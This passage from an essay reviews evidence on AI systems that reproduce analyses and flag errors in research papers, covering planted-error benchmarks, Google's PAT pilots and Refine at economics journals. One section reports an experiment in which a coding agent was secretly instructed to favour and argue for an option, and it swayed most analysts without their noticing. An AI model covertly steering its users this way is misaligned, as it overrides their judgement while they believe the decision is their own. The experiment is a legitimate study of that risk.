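The chat transcripts, which the organisers made public, can only partly settle the matter. They can show whether a team asked about a faulty line of code and was wrongly reassured. But they do not include errors that nobody mentioned, or record how carefully anyone read the code outside the chat. The human-only teams have no equivalent record for comparison.

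A difference in effort may best explain the results. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that skilled coders may have tried harder in the human-only arm, while people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. Participants became co-authors regardless of how well they did and could leave when they thought they had finished.

Reproducing a table and proposing two robustness checks both have obvious end points. Minor errors, such as missing packages, tend to turn up as soon as someone runs the code. But a search for major errors lasts as long as the team is willing to continue, and this was the task on which the assisted teams fell behind. The same pattern would appear if people searched less because they trusted ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

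### Coding agents since 2024

The trial can be criticised for testing tools that are now obsolete, and for the AI-led arm this criticism is largely correct. The 37% reproduction rate is partly due to a chat window that could not run Stata or R, so people had to pass files and error messages back and forth. Newer coding agents do this work themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), for example, agents could run commands and install Python or R packages without help.

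ChatGPT also improved during 2024, but this made little difference to the trial. The gap in reproduction rates between human-only and AI-led teams was over 50 percentage points at most events and narrowed slightly at the last one. OpenAI's first reasoning model was available for the final three events, but it could not open files.

Tests in 2026 produced much better results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) introduced a set of 221 tasks from four disciplines. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, reproduced a large share of the findings when they had the original data and code, and Claude Code reproduced considerably more than Codex.

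Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which agents had to write the whole analysis from scratch. They gave the agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but withheld the code and the numbers to be reproduced. The best three agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time, and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

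Rewriting the analysis from scratch can expose errors that rerunning the old code would repeat. An agent that followed the description in the terrorism study would give countries without attacks a value of 0. Its results would probably differ from the published ones, and a person could then look for the reason. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, have built a similar prototype that flags discrepancies for human checkers. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, describe a workflow for replicating large numbers of whole papers.

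But a discrepancy may also come from the agent's own mistake or from a vague description in the paper. People had already verified that the 48 papers were reproducible, yet up to 30% of the best agents' coefficients fell outside the original confidence intervals. If every such result were flagged, a person would have to investigate many discrepancies that were not the authors' errors. Investigating them would take far longer than looking up a reference.

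Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers an experiment in which 936 AI agents each published a study. Running the studies' code on their data revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

In the 221-task test, giving agents the published paper modestly improved their performance but biased them on tasks where missing data made reproduction impossible. An agent that has seen the expected number may be less likely to report that it cannot reproduce that number. A university that uses agents for this work could withhold the published results until the agent has produced its own, as Kohler and colleagues did.

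These tests overturn the trial's finding that AI mostly fails to reproduce results when it leads the work. They don't show whether the agents would find the errors in the twelve flawed studies, because an agent can reproduce a number from faulty code. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with teams of people using coding agents, so we don't know whether such teams would still find fewer major errors than teams working without AI.

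The closest recent evidence is an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to favour a randomly chosen option and argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

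The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Even so, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

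Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But the experiment makes it more plausible that misplaced trust explains the earlier trial's results, and suggests that better tools will not remove this misplaced trust. An analyst who changes a sound decision after hearing the agent's argument may also stop looking for errors if the agent reports that the code looks fine.

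Agents could still improve the final result if they catch more errors than their users overlook. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised one would be.

Some people are already using AI to check research on a scale that no team could manage by hand. *The Coming Replication Revolution* (Pielke, November 2026) described an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality are used to argue for taxing wealth. The audit listed 147 serious problems, classing 53 as major defects and 94 as contested choices. It found that the main results generally kept their direction but often changed in size.

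Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before a Californian vote on taxing billionaires. The list contains so many contested choices that economists will disagree about much of it even if the AI made no mistakes. The auditor published the findings without the code or data, so anyone who wants to check them will have to redo the work.

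## AI-reported errors in research papers, checked by experts

Many papers come without data or code, so nobody can rerun their analysis. A language model can still read the whole text, look for mistakes in the equations, tables and arguments, and list them for an expert to confirm. This is a sequential check, because the expert examines only the passages on the list.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Experts examined only 316 of the roughly 11,650 reported mistakes, so most are unconfirmed.

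### How the checker works

1. Software converts the PDF into text.
2. GPT-5 reads the text and lists objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong derivative or a total that doesn't add up. Its instructions exclude novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments.
3. A second GPT-5 reviewer rechecks each item, deletes the ones that look like false alarms, and marks the more serious ones as potentially substantive.
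4. A smaller model sorts the flags by where the mistake appears.
5. GPT-5 proposes a correction, or reports that there is no immediate fix.

Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0% of the flags, ordinary text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and cross-references for 5.3%. Many were small. One robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another defined an "unbiased" estimator using the definition of "consistent", which is a different property.

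### What the experts confirmed

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves and judged all 316 flags. They found that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

This is a good result for such a difficult task, but the people who confirmed the flags had built the tool, and they could see the AI's explanation when they judged each flag. The sample also left out the 73% of papers without a potentially substantive flag, so the checker's precision on those papers is unknown. If it is the same as in the sample, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper.

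The experts classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, meaning that they affected a conclusion or were likely to confuse a typical reader. For example, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. More seriously, a faulty step in a 2020 paper on optimal control invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues do not count how many of the 86 were this serious, but they say most of the mistakes they found leave the main conclusions intact.

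The checker's severity labels are only a rough guide to which flags to read first. It marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the experts agreed with it on 62. Someone who read only the flags marked substantive would have missed 24 of the 86 mistakes that the experts considered substantive.

### One confirmed flag and one rejected flag

An ICLR 2021 paper described a neural network that summarises a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point starts with a value, which a function F updates. A final step pools the old and new values without recording which point they came from. According to the paper's theorem, different graphs always get different summaries if each of the network's functions gives different outputs for different inputs.

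The checker objected to one step of the proof, which assumed that two graphs with the same summary must have the same values at each point. The expert then found a counterexample:

- The first graph has two unconnected points with the values 0 and 2. The second has two unconnected points with the values 1 and 3.
- F changes 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2. Different inputs give different outputs, as the theorem requires.
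- In the first graph, the old values are 0 and 2 and the new ones are 1 and 3. In the second, the old values are 1 and 3 and the new ones are 0 and 2.
- Both graphs therefore pool the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and get the same summary.

The expert found that the theorem was false as stated. The AI had shown only that the proof had a gap, which might have been repairable, so the expert's work added a good deal.

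The experts rejected a flag on another paper. The paper gave a limit on how far a sample statistic can be from the true population value, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The software that converted the PDF dropped the square root sign, so the checker read 1/n and reported a mistake. For a sample of 10,000, 1/√n is 1/100 and 1/n is 1/10,000. The checker was right that 1/n would be wrong, but anyone who opened the PDF could see in seconds that the paper has 1/√n.

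Other false alarms came from unusual notation. One paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker flagged the notation, perhaps because most authors use Z for something else.

### How many errors the checkers miss

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues made three copies of each of five papers they had co-written and planted six mistakes in each copy, for a total of 90. The checker found 60% of them, doing best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). If that recall and the precision above both hold for ordinary papers, the average paper contains about 6.5 objective mistakes and the checker finds 3.9 of them.

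Four other groups have planted errors on a larger scale or in other fields.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 AI papers, three copies each | 90 | 60% (GPT-5) |
| *FLAWS* | AI papers from ICML 2025 | 713, one per copy | 39.1% (GPT-5) |
| *PaperAudit-Bench* | 46 AI papers from NeurIPS 2025 | More than 10 per copy | 62% (GPT-5) |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 24 papers from eight subject areas | Dozens per paper | 71.6% (GPT-5.5) |
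| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 10 psychology papers | 100 | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

GPT-5 scored between 39% and 62% in the first three tests, so scores depend heavily on which errors are used. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermined a paper's central claims. They then asked the same model to find each error and discarded those it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived this and earlier filters. GPT-5's detection score of 39% was low partly because of this selection and partly because the researchers let a model flag only ten passages per paper, so that it could not score well by flagging most of the text. GPT-5's first suggestion was correct for 9% of the errors, and one of its first three was correct for 19%.

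*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used no such filter. GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors when it read each paper in a single pass, and 62% when it worked section by section with a summary of the whole paper.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Chenhao Tan at the University of Chicago, tested complete review tools as well as models on their own, using papers ranging from econometrics to genomics. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the same university that is not an OpenAI product. It reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 85.2% of errors in experimental design or interpretation, but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. Mathematics, however, was the easiest category for Bianchi and colleagues' checker,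 so there is no general rule yet about which kinds of error AI finds best.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

Reviewer3, a commercial review tool, did worst, and it also found only 26.5% of the errors in the Chicago test. It is designed to report a few important problems rather than everything it detects, so its low recall is partly deliberate. But it missed about 70% or more of the errors in both tests, which matters if a university is buying it to catch errors. Refine.ink, a more expensive competitor, found 57 errors in Litvak's test. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process.

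Combining models helps, though less than their separate scores suggest. In the Chicago test, the six models running in OpenAIReview each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, all six together would have found more than 99%, and the best two alone would have found 91%. The six together found only 83.3%, so they tended to miss the same errors.

People may be a better complement. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with the official reviews of 70 conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those on novelty and other questions about the whole paper. On average, people raised about nine points per paper that no AI tool raised. The comparison does not show whose comments were correct.

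In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statements on preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and on whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and reported only the most favorable one. A model that looks for wrong sentences has no sentence to flag here. However, Tu and colleagues found missing ethical disclosures relatively easy for AI to detect. A checklist that includes preregistration and unreported measures might catch some of the seven, although nobody seems to have tried it on these papers.

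### Why planted errors may not resemble natural ones

Someone who plants an error usually leaves the rest of the paper alone, so the new sentence conflicts with something elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues largely selected for such conflicts by having a model keep only edits that contradicted other evidence in the paper or contained an obvious flaw in method. When researchers make a mistake, they tend to carry it through to the tables, abstract and conclusions, so the paper remains consistent. The mistake may not be visible in the text. In the study of terrorism from the reproducibility trial, for example, readers had to open the data to see that countries without attacks had the wrong values.

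The planted errors mostly came from language models, which may produce mistakes that other models easily notice. In Tu and colleagues' test, the models found an average of 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 43% of those planted by Grok 4. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their measured recall.

The measured recall could also be too low, because some of the planted errors are not real errors. One of the Chicago researchers examined 40 and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. If those proportions hold for all the planted errors, and the best system flagged none of the invalid or ambiguous ones, it found about 87% of the valid ones. Litvak only spot-checked his planted errors and says he is somewhat uneasy about this.

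The frequency of errors is also artificial. Nguyen and colleagues planted a median of 46 errors per paper across their full set, far more than a careful author would make. Litvak spread his errors evenly across many categories, although some kinds of mistake are surely more common than others. He started with easier errors, but the models found these so readily that he replaced them with subtler ones. His 71% therefore depends partly on when he stopped making the test harder.

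A test on natural errors avoids these problems. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and the best of the earlier models found only about a fifth of them. Reviewers in the BMJ trial found around 30% of major planted errors, but those were different errors in different papers, so the figures don't show whether people or AI are better at finding errors.

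### The cost of confirming a flag

Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, or less than $1,250 for all 2,500 papers. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how long the experts took. At a hypothetical ten minutes per flag, checking the 316 flags would take about 53 hours, and checking all 11,650 would take one person about a year of full-time work.

In Litvak's results, the amount of reading grows quickly as recall improves. The table lists seven of his eleven systems, and the fourth column gives each system's total comments per planted error found.

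| System | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per planted error found | AI cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |
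| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | Subscription |

Some of the remaining comments may be correct, since the papers had flaws of their own before Litvak altered them. He did not check which comments were right, so the test's precision and false alarm rate are unknown. Somebody has to read every comment to find out which are right. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 19 more planted errors than Claude Opus 4.8 and made 285 more comments, or 15 for each extra error. The eleven systems that together found 93 planted errors made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. A smaller set would probably find nearly as many errors, since Litvak found that the gain from adding systems soon levels off.

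Counting expert time also changes which tool is cheapest. Litvak calculates that Refine.ink cost $8.77 per planted error found, against about four cents for GPT-5.5. But if an expert who costs $50 an hour spends ten minutes on each comment, the total is about $53 per error for Refine.ink and $60 for GPT-5.5, because Refine.ink makes fewer comments. GPT-5.5 still finds more errors, and different assumptions could easily change the cost ranking, but the software is clearly a minor part of the cost.

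Even good papers get many comments. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 15.8 comments on conference papers that Nguyen and colleagues classed as high quality, compared with 22.2 on low-quality ones.

Users of OpenAIReview's public website voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. False alarms were the most common reason for a dislike (109 comments), according to an AI classification that the researchers partly checked. Users disliked another 63 comments that were correct. Users could also mark a comment as "resolved", and they did this more often for comments they disliked (41%) than for those they liked (24%). Some users evidently marked comments as resolved just to dismiss them, so resolved comments can't be counted as confirmed errors.

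Experts can also be too quick to dismiss an error report from AI. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a chemist, Sebastian Pios, whose AI model repeatedly gave boiling points that differed from those in a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original literature and found the mistakes in the database.

Authors can probably confirm reported errors in their own papers fastest, since they know what they meant and have the original files. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that authors run a checker before submission. Its suggested corrections could save them some work, though they would have to check these too. Experts examined 207 corrections and found that 157 (75.8%) properly fixed the mistake.

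Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI said that checking its output takes up more than a quarter of the time saved.

### Flags published before anyone confirms them

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, published a list of 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers that he had found with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were mistakes by the AI. The announcement said the project had audited 50,000 papers, but most of them got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

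Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few errors the AI had reported in papers he knew. The first concerned a study of how a galaxy's mass relates to its share of heavy elements. According to the AI's report, the simulations matched observations only by mixing different calibration methods. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he did not consider it an error. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, a practice researchers in the field generally avoid.

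Torrey's sample is too small to estimate the precision of the whole list. But this flag was about how strongly to word a claim, which is a matter of judgement that Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore. Even if the list matched their precision of 83.2%, about 150 of the 872 flags would be wrong, and each of those would be a false public accusation against a named group of authors. Those authors must either spend time replying or leave the accusation unanswered. The economists Saez and Zucman were in a similar position after the anonymous audit of their work.

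Bianchi and colleagues avoided this by paraphrasing their examples and leaving out the papers' titles. But this means readers of the 2021 graph paper still have no warning that its theorem is false.

Others can also report unconfirmed flags as confirmed errors. Bianchi and colleagues found that the average number of flags in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, which Qazinform reported as a 55% rise in objective errors. Flags also increased over time when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer papers do not fully explain the rise. But Bianchi and colleagues give one precision figure for all years together, so false alarms could account for some of the rise if newer papers are harder for the checker to read.

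Qazinform also describes an audit by SAI Labs of 168 papers that ICML, a large AI conference, had selected for talks in 2026. AI agents tried to reproduce the papers' main claims. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. The other 58 papers may contain errors, but missing materials or a failure by the agents could also explain the result.

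In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas of mathematics that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed that all five were real before writing about them. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, in a section he had doubted for some time. With only five flags, the true precision could still be as low as about 50%. The flags were few and within his specialism, and he could settle all of them himself.

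A Stanford project, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, has prepared files on 50 papers from two optimisation journals. Each file links the paper's claims to code, calculations and possible errors. The project states that it has not yet established precision, recall or how common errors are, and plans to have authors and experts judge the findings next.

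## Google's error checker for authors at STOC and ICML

Authors can usually judge a reported error in their own paper faster than an outside expert can. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reads a paper before submission and reports possible mistakes to the authors. Google piloted PAT at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and at the machine learning conference ICML in January 2026. Reviewers and conference chairs never saw the reports, so the authors decided what to change, if anything.

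### How the tool reads a paper

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why they rejected two simpler designs. A single call to a language model can run out of room for its reasoning before it has worked through a long proof. Running the model many times and pooling the results finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In their example, each run reports 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Ten runs leave a person with about 100 items to read and, if the runs are independent, only about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the critical error is among them. The runs may also concentrate on the same pages and neglect others.

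PAT divides the work instead:

1. One AI agent sorts the pages into segments that belong together, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
2. The same agent gives each segment a computing budget according to how dense and complex it is.
3. Review agents check the segments, with the full paper available as context. They use Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, or another in-house method of spending more computation on a problem.
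4. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates, and searches the web to catch papers or theorems that the other agents invented.

At STOC, Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gave authors a summary of their paper's contributions, a list of potential mistakes and improvements, and a list of minor corrections (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). PAT does not score or rank papers.

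Authors can catch an invented theorem with a web search, but a search is little help when the checker wrongly flags a step in a new proof as an error. They have to check that step themselves.

### The test on retracted and corrected papers

Jayaram and colleagues measured recall on SPOT, the collection of published errors of which the best earlier models found only about a fifth. They kept the equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, which left 29 errors in 26 papers.

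| Method | Errors found, of 29 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 55.2% |
| PAT, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 89.7% |

The "34% improvement" that Jayaram and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points. In relative terms, PAT found 62.5% more errors than the single call. It missed 3 errors, compared with 13 for the single call. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, the single call accepted a false claim about certain maps, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

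The 29 errors are researchers' own mistakes rather than planted ones, but the sample is so small that PAT's true recall on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The errors were also already public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

The larger gap is that Jayaram and colleagues did not measure precision. They checked whether each report contained the known error but did not count how many of its other flags were wrong, so a tool that flagged every line of every proof would have scored 100%. They argue that nearly all of these authors would have caught their errors if they had used PAT, but this assumes that an author would recognise the one correct flag among the rest.

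The economist Alexis Akira Toda got much less encouraging results when he tested Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Refine, a commercial checker, on four published papers in economic theory. He had helped to identify or correct an error in each paper. None of the tools found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Four papers are too few to estimate recall, and Toda did not test PAT. He still thinks a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review.

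### What authors reported

PAT checked more than 4,700 submissions in the two pilots. About 4,500 were for ICML, roughly 18% of its 24,371 submissions, which leaves around 200 for STOC. The participation rate was much higher at STOC, where authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the pilot. Both conferences surveyed authors afterwards.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
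|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| PAT made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a significant theory problem that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | Not reported | 31% |

The 11.6% at STOC is about 14 people. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the ICML figure of 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory. They suggest that ICML papers had more theory problems because authors there may be less rigorous about proofs. Neither figure is a count of false theorems. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, described an error that was easy to fix but took him two hours to write down.

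The survey results do not include the share of authors who changed their papers. The closest figures are in the last three rows other than factuality, which suggest that most respondents changed at least some wording and that a substantial minority did more.

Wrong flags were evidently common. About 44% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents did not rate the feedback as mostly factual. Authors complained of wrong dates and outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and false claims that a proof was incorrect. Jayaram and colleagues have worked on the dates, outdated knowledge and misread PDFs with better search and PDF reading, but they regard false claims about proofs as a problem for any system built on language models. When announcing the ICML pilot, the organisers hoped PAT would act as a "high-precision filter" (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *ICML Experimental Program using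 Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*), but nobody has published its precision. Respondents still overwhelmingly wanted to use PAT again, so they presumably thought a few good flags were worth sorting through the bad ones.

These surveys are not strong evidence. Respondents chose to use PAT and then chose to answer. The retrospective reports 869 ICML responses, which cover at most 19% of the papers checked, since some may have come from the same paper. Google staff developed the tool and co-wrote every published evaluation of it.

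The published figures also conflict. In the later paper, 90.7% of ICML respondents found PAT "very" or "mostly" helpful, but in the retrospective only 73.3% did. The extra 136 responses cannot explain this, because even if all of those people had been dissatisfied, the share would have fallen only to about 77%. The two analyses may have grouped the answers differently.

ICML could fairly easily have run a better test. It gave each eligible author a voucher for one paper. It could have allocated some of these vouchers at random and had experts compare the errors remaining in papers with and without a PAT report.

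### One bug before the deadline

One group of STOC authors learned from PAT that they had misapplied a technique, which made their proof entirely incorrect. They called it an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". They repaired the proof, but had to change the argument completely and add seven or eight pages.

They did not publish the details, but an invented example can show how a simple slip has such large consequences. Under Markov's inequality, a standard tool in probability, the chance that a quantity reaches a value *a* is at most its average divided by *a*. The inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative.

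Suppose a proof applies the inequality to a quantity X that is equally likely to be 10 or −10. The average of X is 0, so the inequality would give X no chance of reaching 10, when the true chance is one half. The algebra after this step may be correct, and a reader who assumes the authors checked the condition will not notice the mistake. A checker that compares the condition with the definition of X can find it immediately. The authors then need a different inequality, which may give a weaker limit, and a new argument for everything that relied on the old limit.

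In the STOC case, PAT ran only once on each manuscript, so it did not check the new pages containing the repair. The authors wrote these pages shortly before a deadline, after months of working with the old argument, so the pages were probably the least examined part of the paper. A second run on only the changed sections would have been sensible.

Google has since expanded the programme on much the same terms. NeurIPS (2026) offered PAT to its authors, and ICLR followed in September with a version that uses stronger models, which Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues announced in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*. ICLR still allowed only one run per paper and warned that papers submitted in the last day or two, when many authors finish writing, might get less computation.

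### Leaving the decision to the author

Authors can fix a proof before anyone has relied on it, but they also want to submit. An author who has two days before the deadline and a flag that would take a week to resolve can decide that the tool is probably wrong, and no reviewer will know about the flag. The ICML organisers advised authors who disagreed with a suggestion to consider adding a justification to pre-empt the same criticism from a reviewer. This advice is useful if the author is right, but otherwise it helps a weak argument get past reviewers who might have stopped it.

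I doubt many theorists would knowingly submit a false theorem, because other researchers may build on it and find the error. Misplaced confidence seems a more likely problem. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error and the tool finds 70% of these. It correctly flags 14 papers, and 6 of the other 86 still contain a serious error. The absence of a warning therefore lowers the risk of a serious error from 20% to 7%. But co-authors who skip their own final reading because of it will lose some of that benefit, and the pilots did not measure whether anyone skipped it.

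A proof assistant such as Lean gives much stronger assurance than PAT because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Translating a paper into Lean by hand can take an expert weeks. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) introduces a system that does much of the translation automatically and consults the authors, since the right reading of a statement depends on what they intended. A person still has to confirm that the theorem Lean accepted is the one the paper claims. After that, Lean's acceptance covers the whole proof, whereas PAT might give no warnings only because it missed something.

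### Four levels of AI involvement

Jayaram and colleagues place the pilots at the lowest of four levels, which they call roles, and describe what each could gain or damage.

| Role of the AI | What people do | Expected gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool for authors | Authors decide what to change | More rigorous papers | Weak papers look stronger, so reviewers must work harder to recognise them |
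| 2. Tool for reviewers | Reviewers write and answer for the final review | A faster start | Reviewers spend their time checking the AI, or hide its use and defend its mistakes |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | A chair weighs the reviews and decides | Fewer hours of human reviewing | Invented criticisms influence acceptance |
| 4. Full automation | Nobody reviews individual papers | Speed, and possibly more consistent decisions | Less diversity of opinion, plus the risks above |

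In Role 3, the AI and the human reviewers do not see each other's reviews before submitting their own, so the check is parallel. An intermediate "Role 3.5" lets the AI recommend acceptance or rejection as well as check facts. In the most extreme version, AI writes every review and the chair reads only those reviews, so errors that the AI misses would go unnoticed, as in a sequential check.

The argument for Role 4 relies partly on how inconsistent people are. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. At the acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees' decisions were closer to chance than to perfect agreement, although disagreement fell to 16% without the borderline papers.

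But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two copies of one AI system could agree on every paper because they make the same mistakes. Jayaram and colleagues also imagine a repository where papers earn a confidence rating by passing repeated rounds of AI review. Authors could revise their papers until the objections stopped, even if they had not fixed the underlying problem. The researchers recognise that authors may learn to game AI reviewers.

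### Refine at the economics journals

Economics journals are introducing a similar check at a later stage. Ben Golub, an economic theorist at Northwestern University, founded the company that makes Refine, the checker that found 57 of 100 planted errors in Litvak's test. In February 2026, a conference on economics and computation offered its authors optional Refine reports a week before the paper deadline (EC'26's *Call for Papers*), much as STOC had done with PAT. By August, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society had agreed to use Refine in their publication processes, according to the company's announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

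The AEA limits its check to papers that have received, or are being seriously considered for, an invitation to revise and resubmit (Rousseau 2026, *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*). Editors will not use the check to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors receive the report and address only the suggestions they find useful.

Rousseau does not say whether editors will also see the report. If they do, an author will find it much harder to ignore a serious flag, but may also spend days rebutting false ones to satisfy an editor. If they don't, authors can still dismiss a correct flag without the editor finding out, as they could with PAT, though the editor would know that a report exists and could ask about it.

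Checking at this stage saves money and attention because most submissions never reach it. Authors who are close to publication also have a strong reason to take the report seriously. But referees may already have spent weeks on a paper whose central result is wrong, and rejected papers can go to another journal unchecked.

*The Economist* and Refine examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that they flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and that one paper in ten had at least one grave error. A human reviewer checked the serious errors, but Refine ran the analysis and benefits from finding problems that journals missed.

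An author choosing freely among 42 suggestions could easily fix the labels on a table and leave a serious error uncorrected. The AEA could reduce this risk without making editors read everything by asking authors to give the editor a short reason for each serious flag they reject. The AEA's evidence so far is a pilot whose participants were "overwhelmingly in favor" of the tool. As with PAT, that measures how much authors liked the reports, not how many errors remained in the papers.

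## AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

In late 2024, the machine learning conference ICLR tried an AI system that looked for faults in reviews, such as vague criticism, instead of searching the papers for errors. It sent private suggestions to the reviewers, who could ignore them. A reviewer can notice a real problem but describe it so vaguely that nobody can act on it. If a review only calls the proofs "unclear", the author doesn't know which step to check, and an editor can't tell whether the objection matters.

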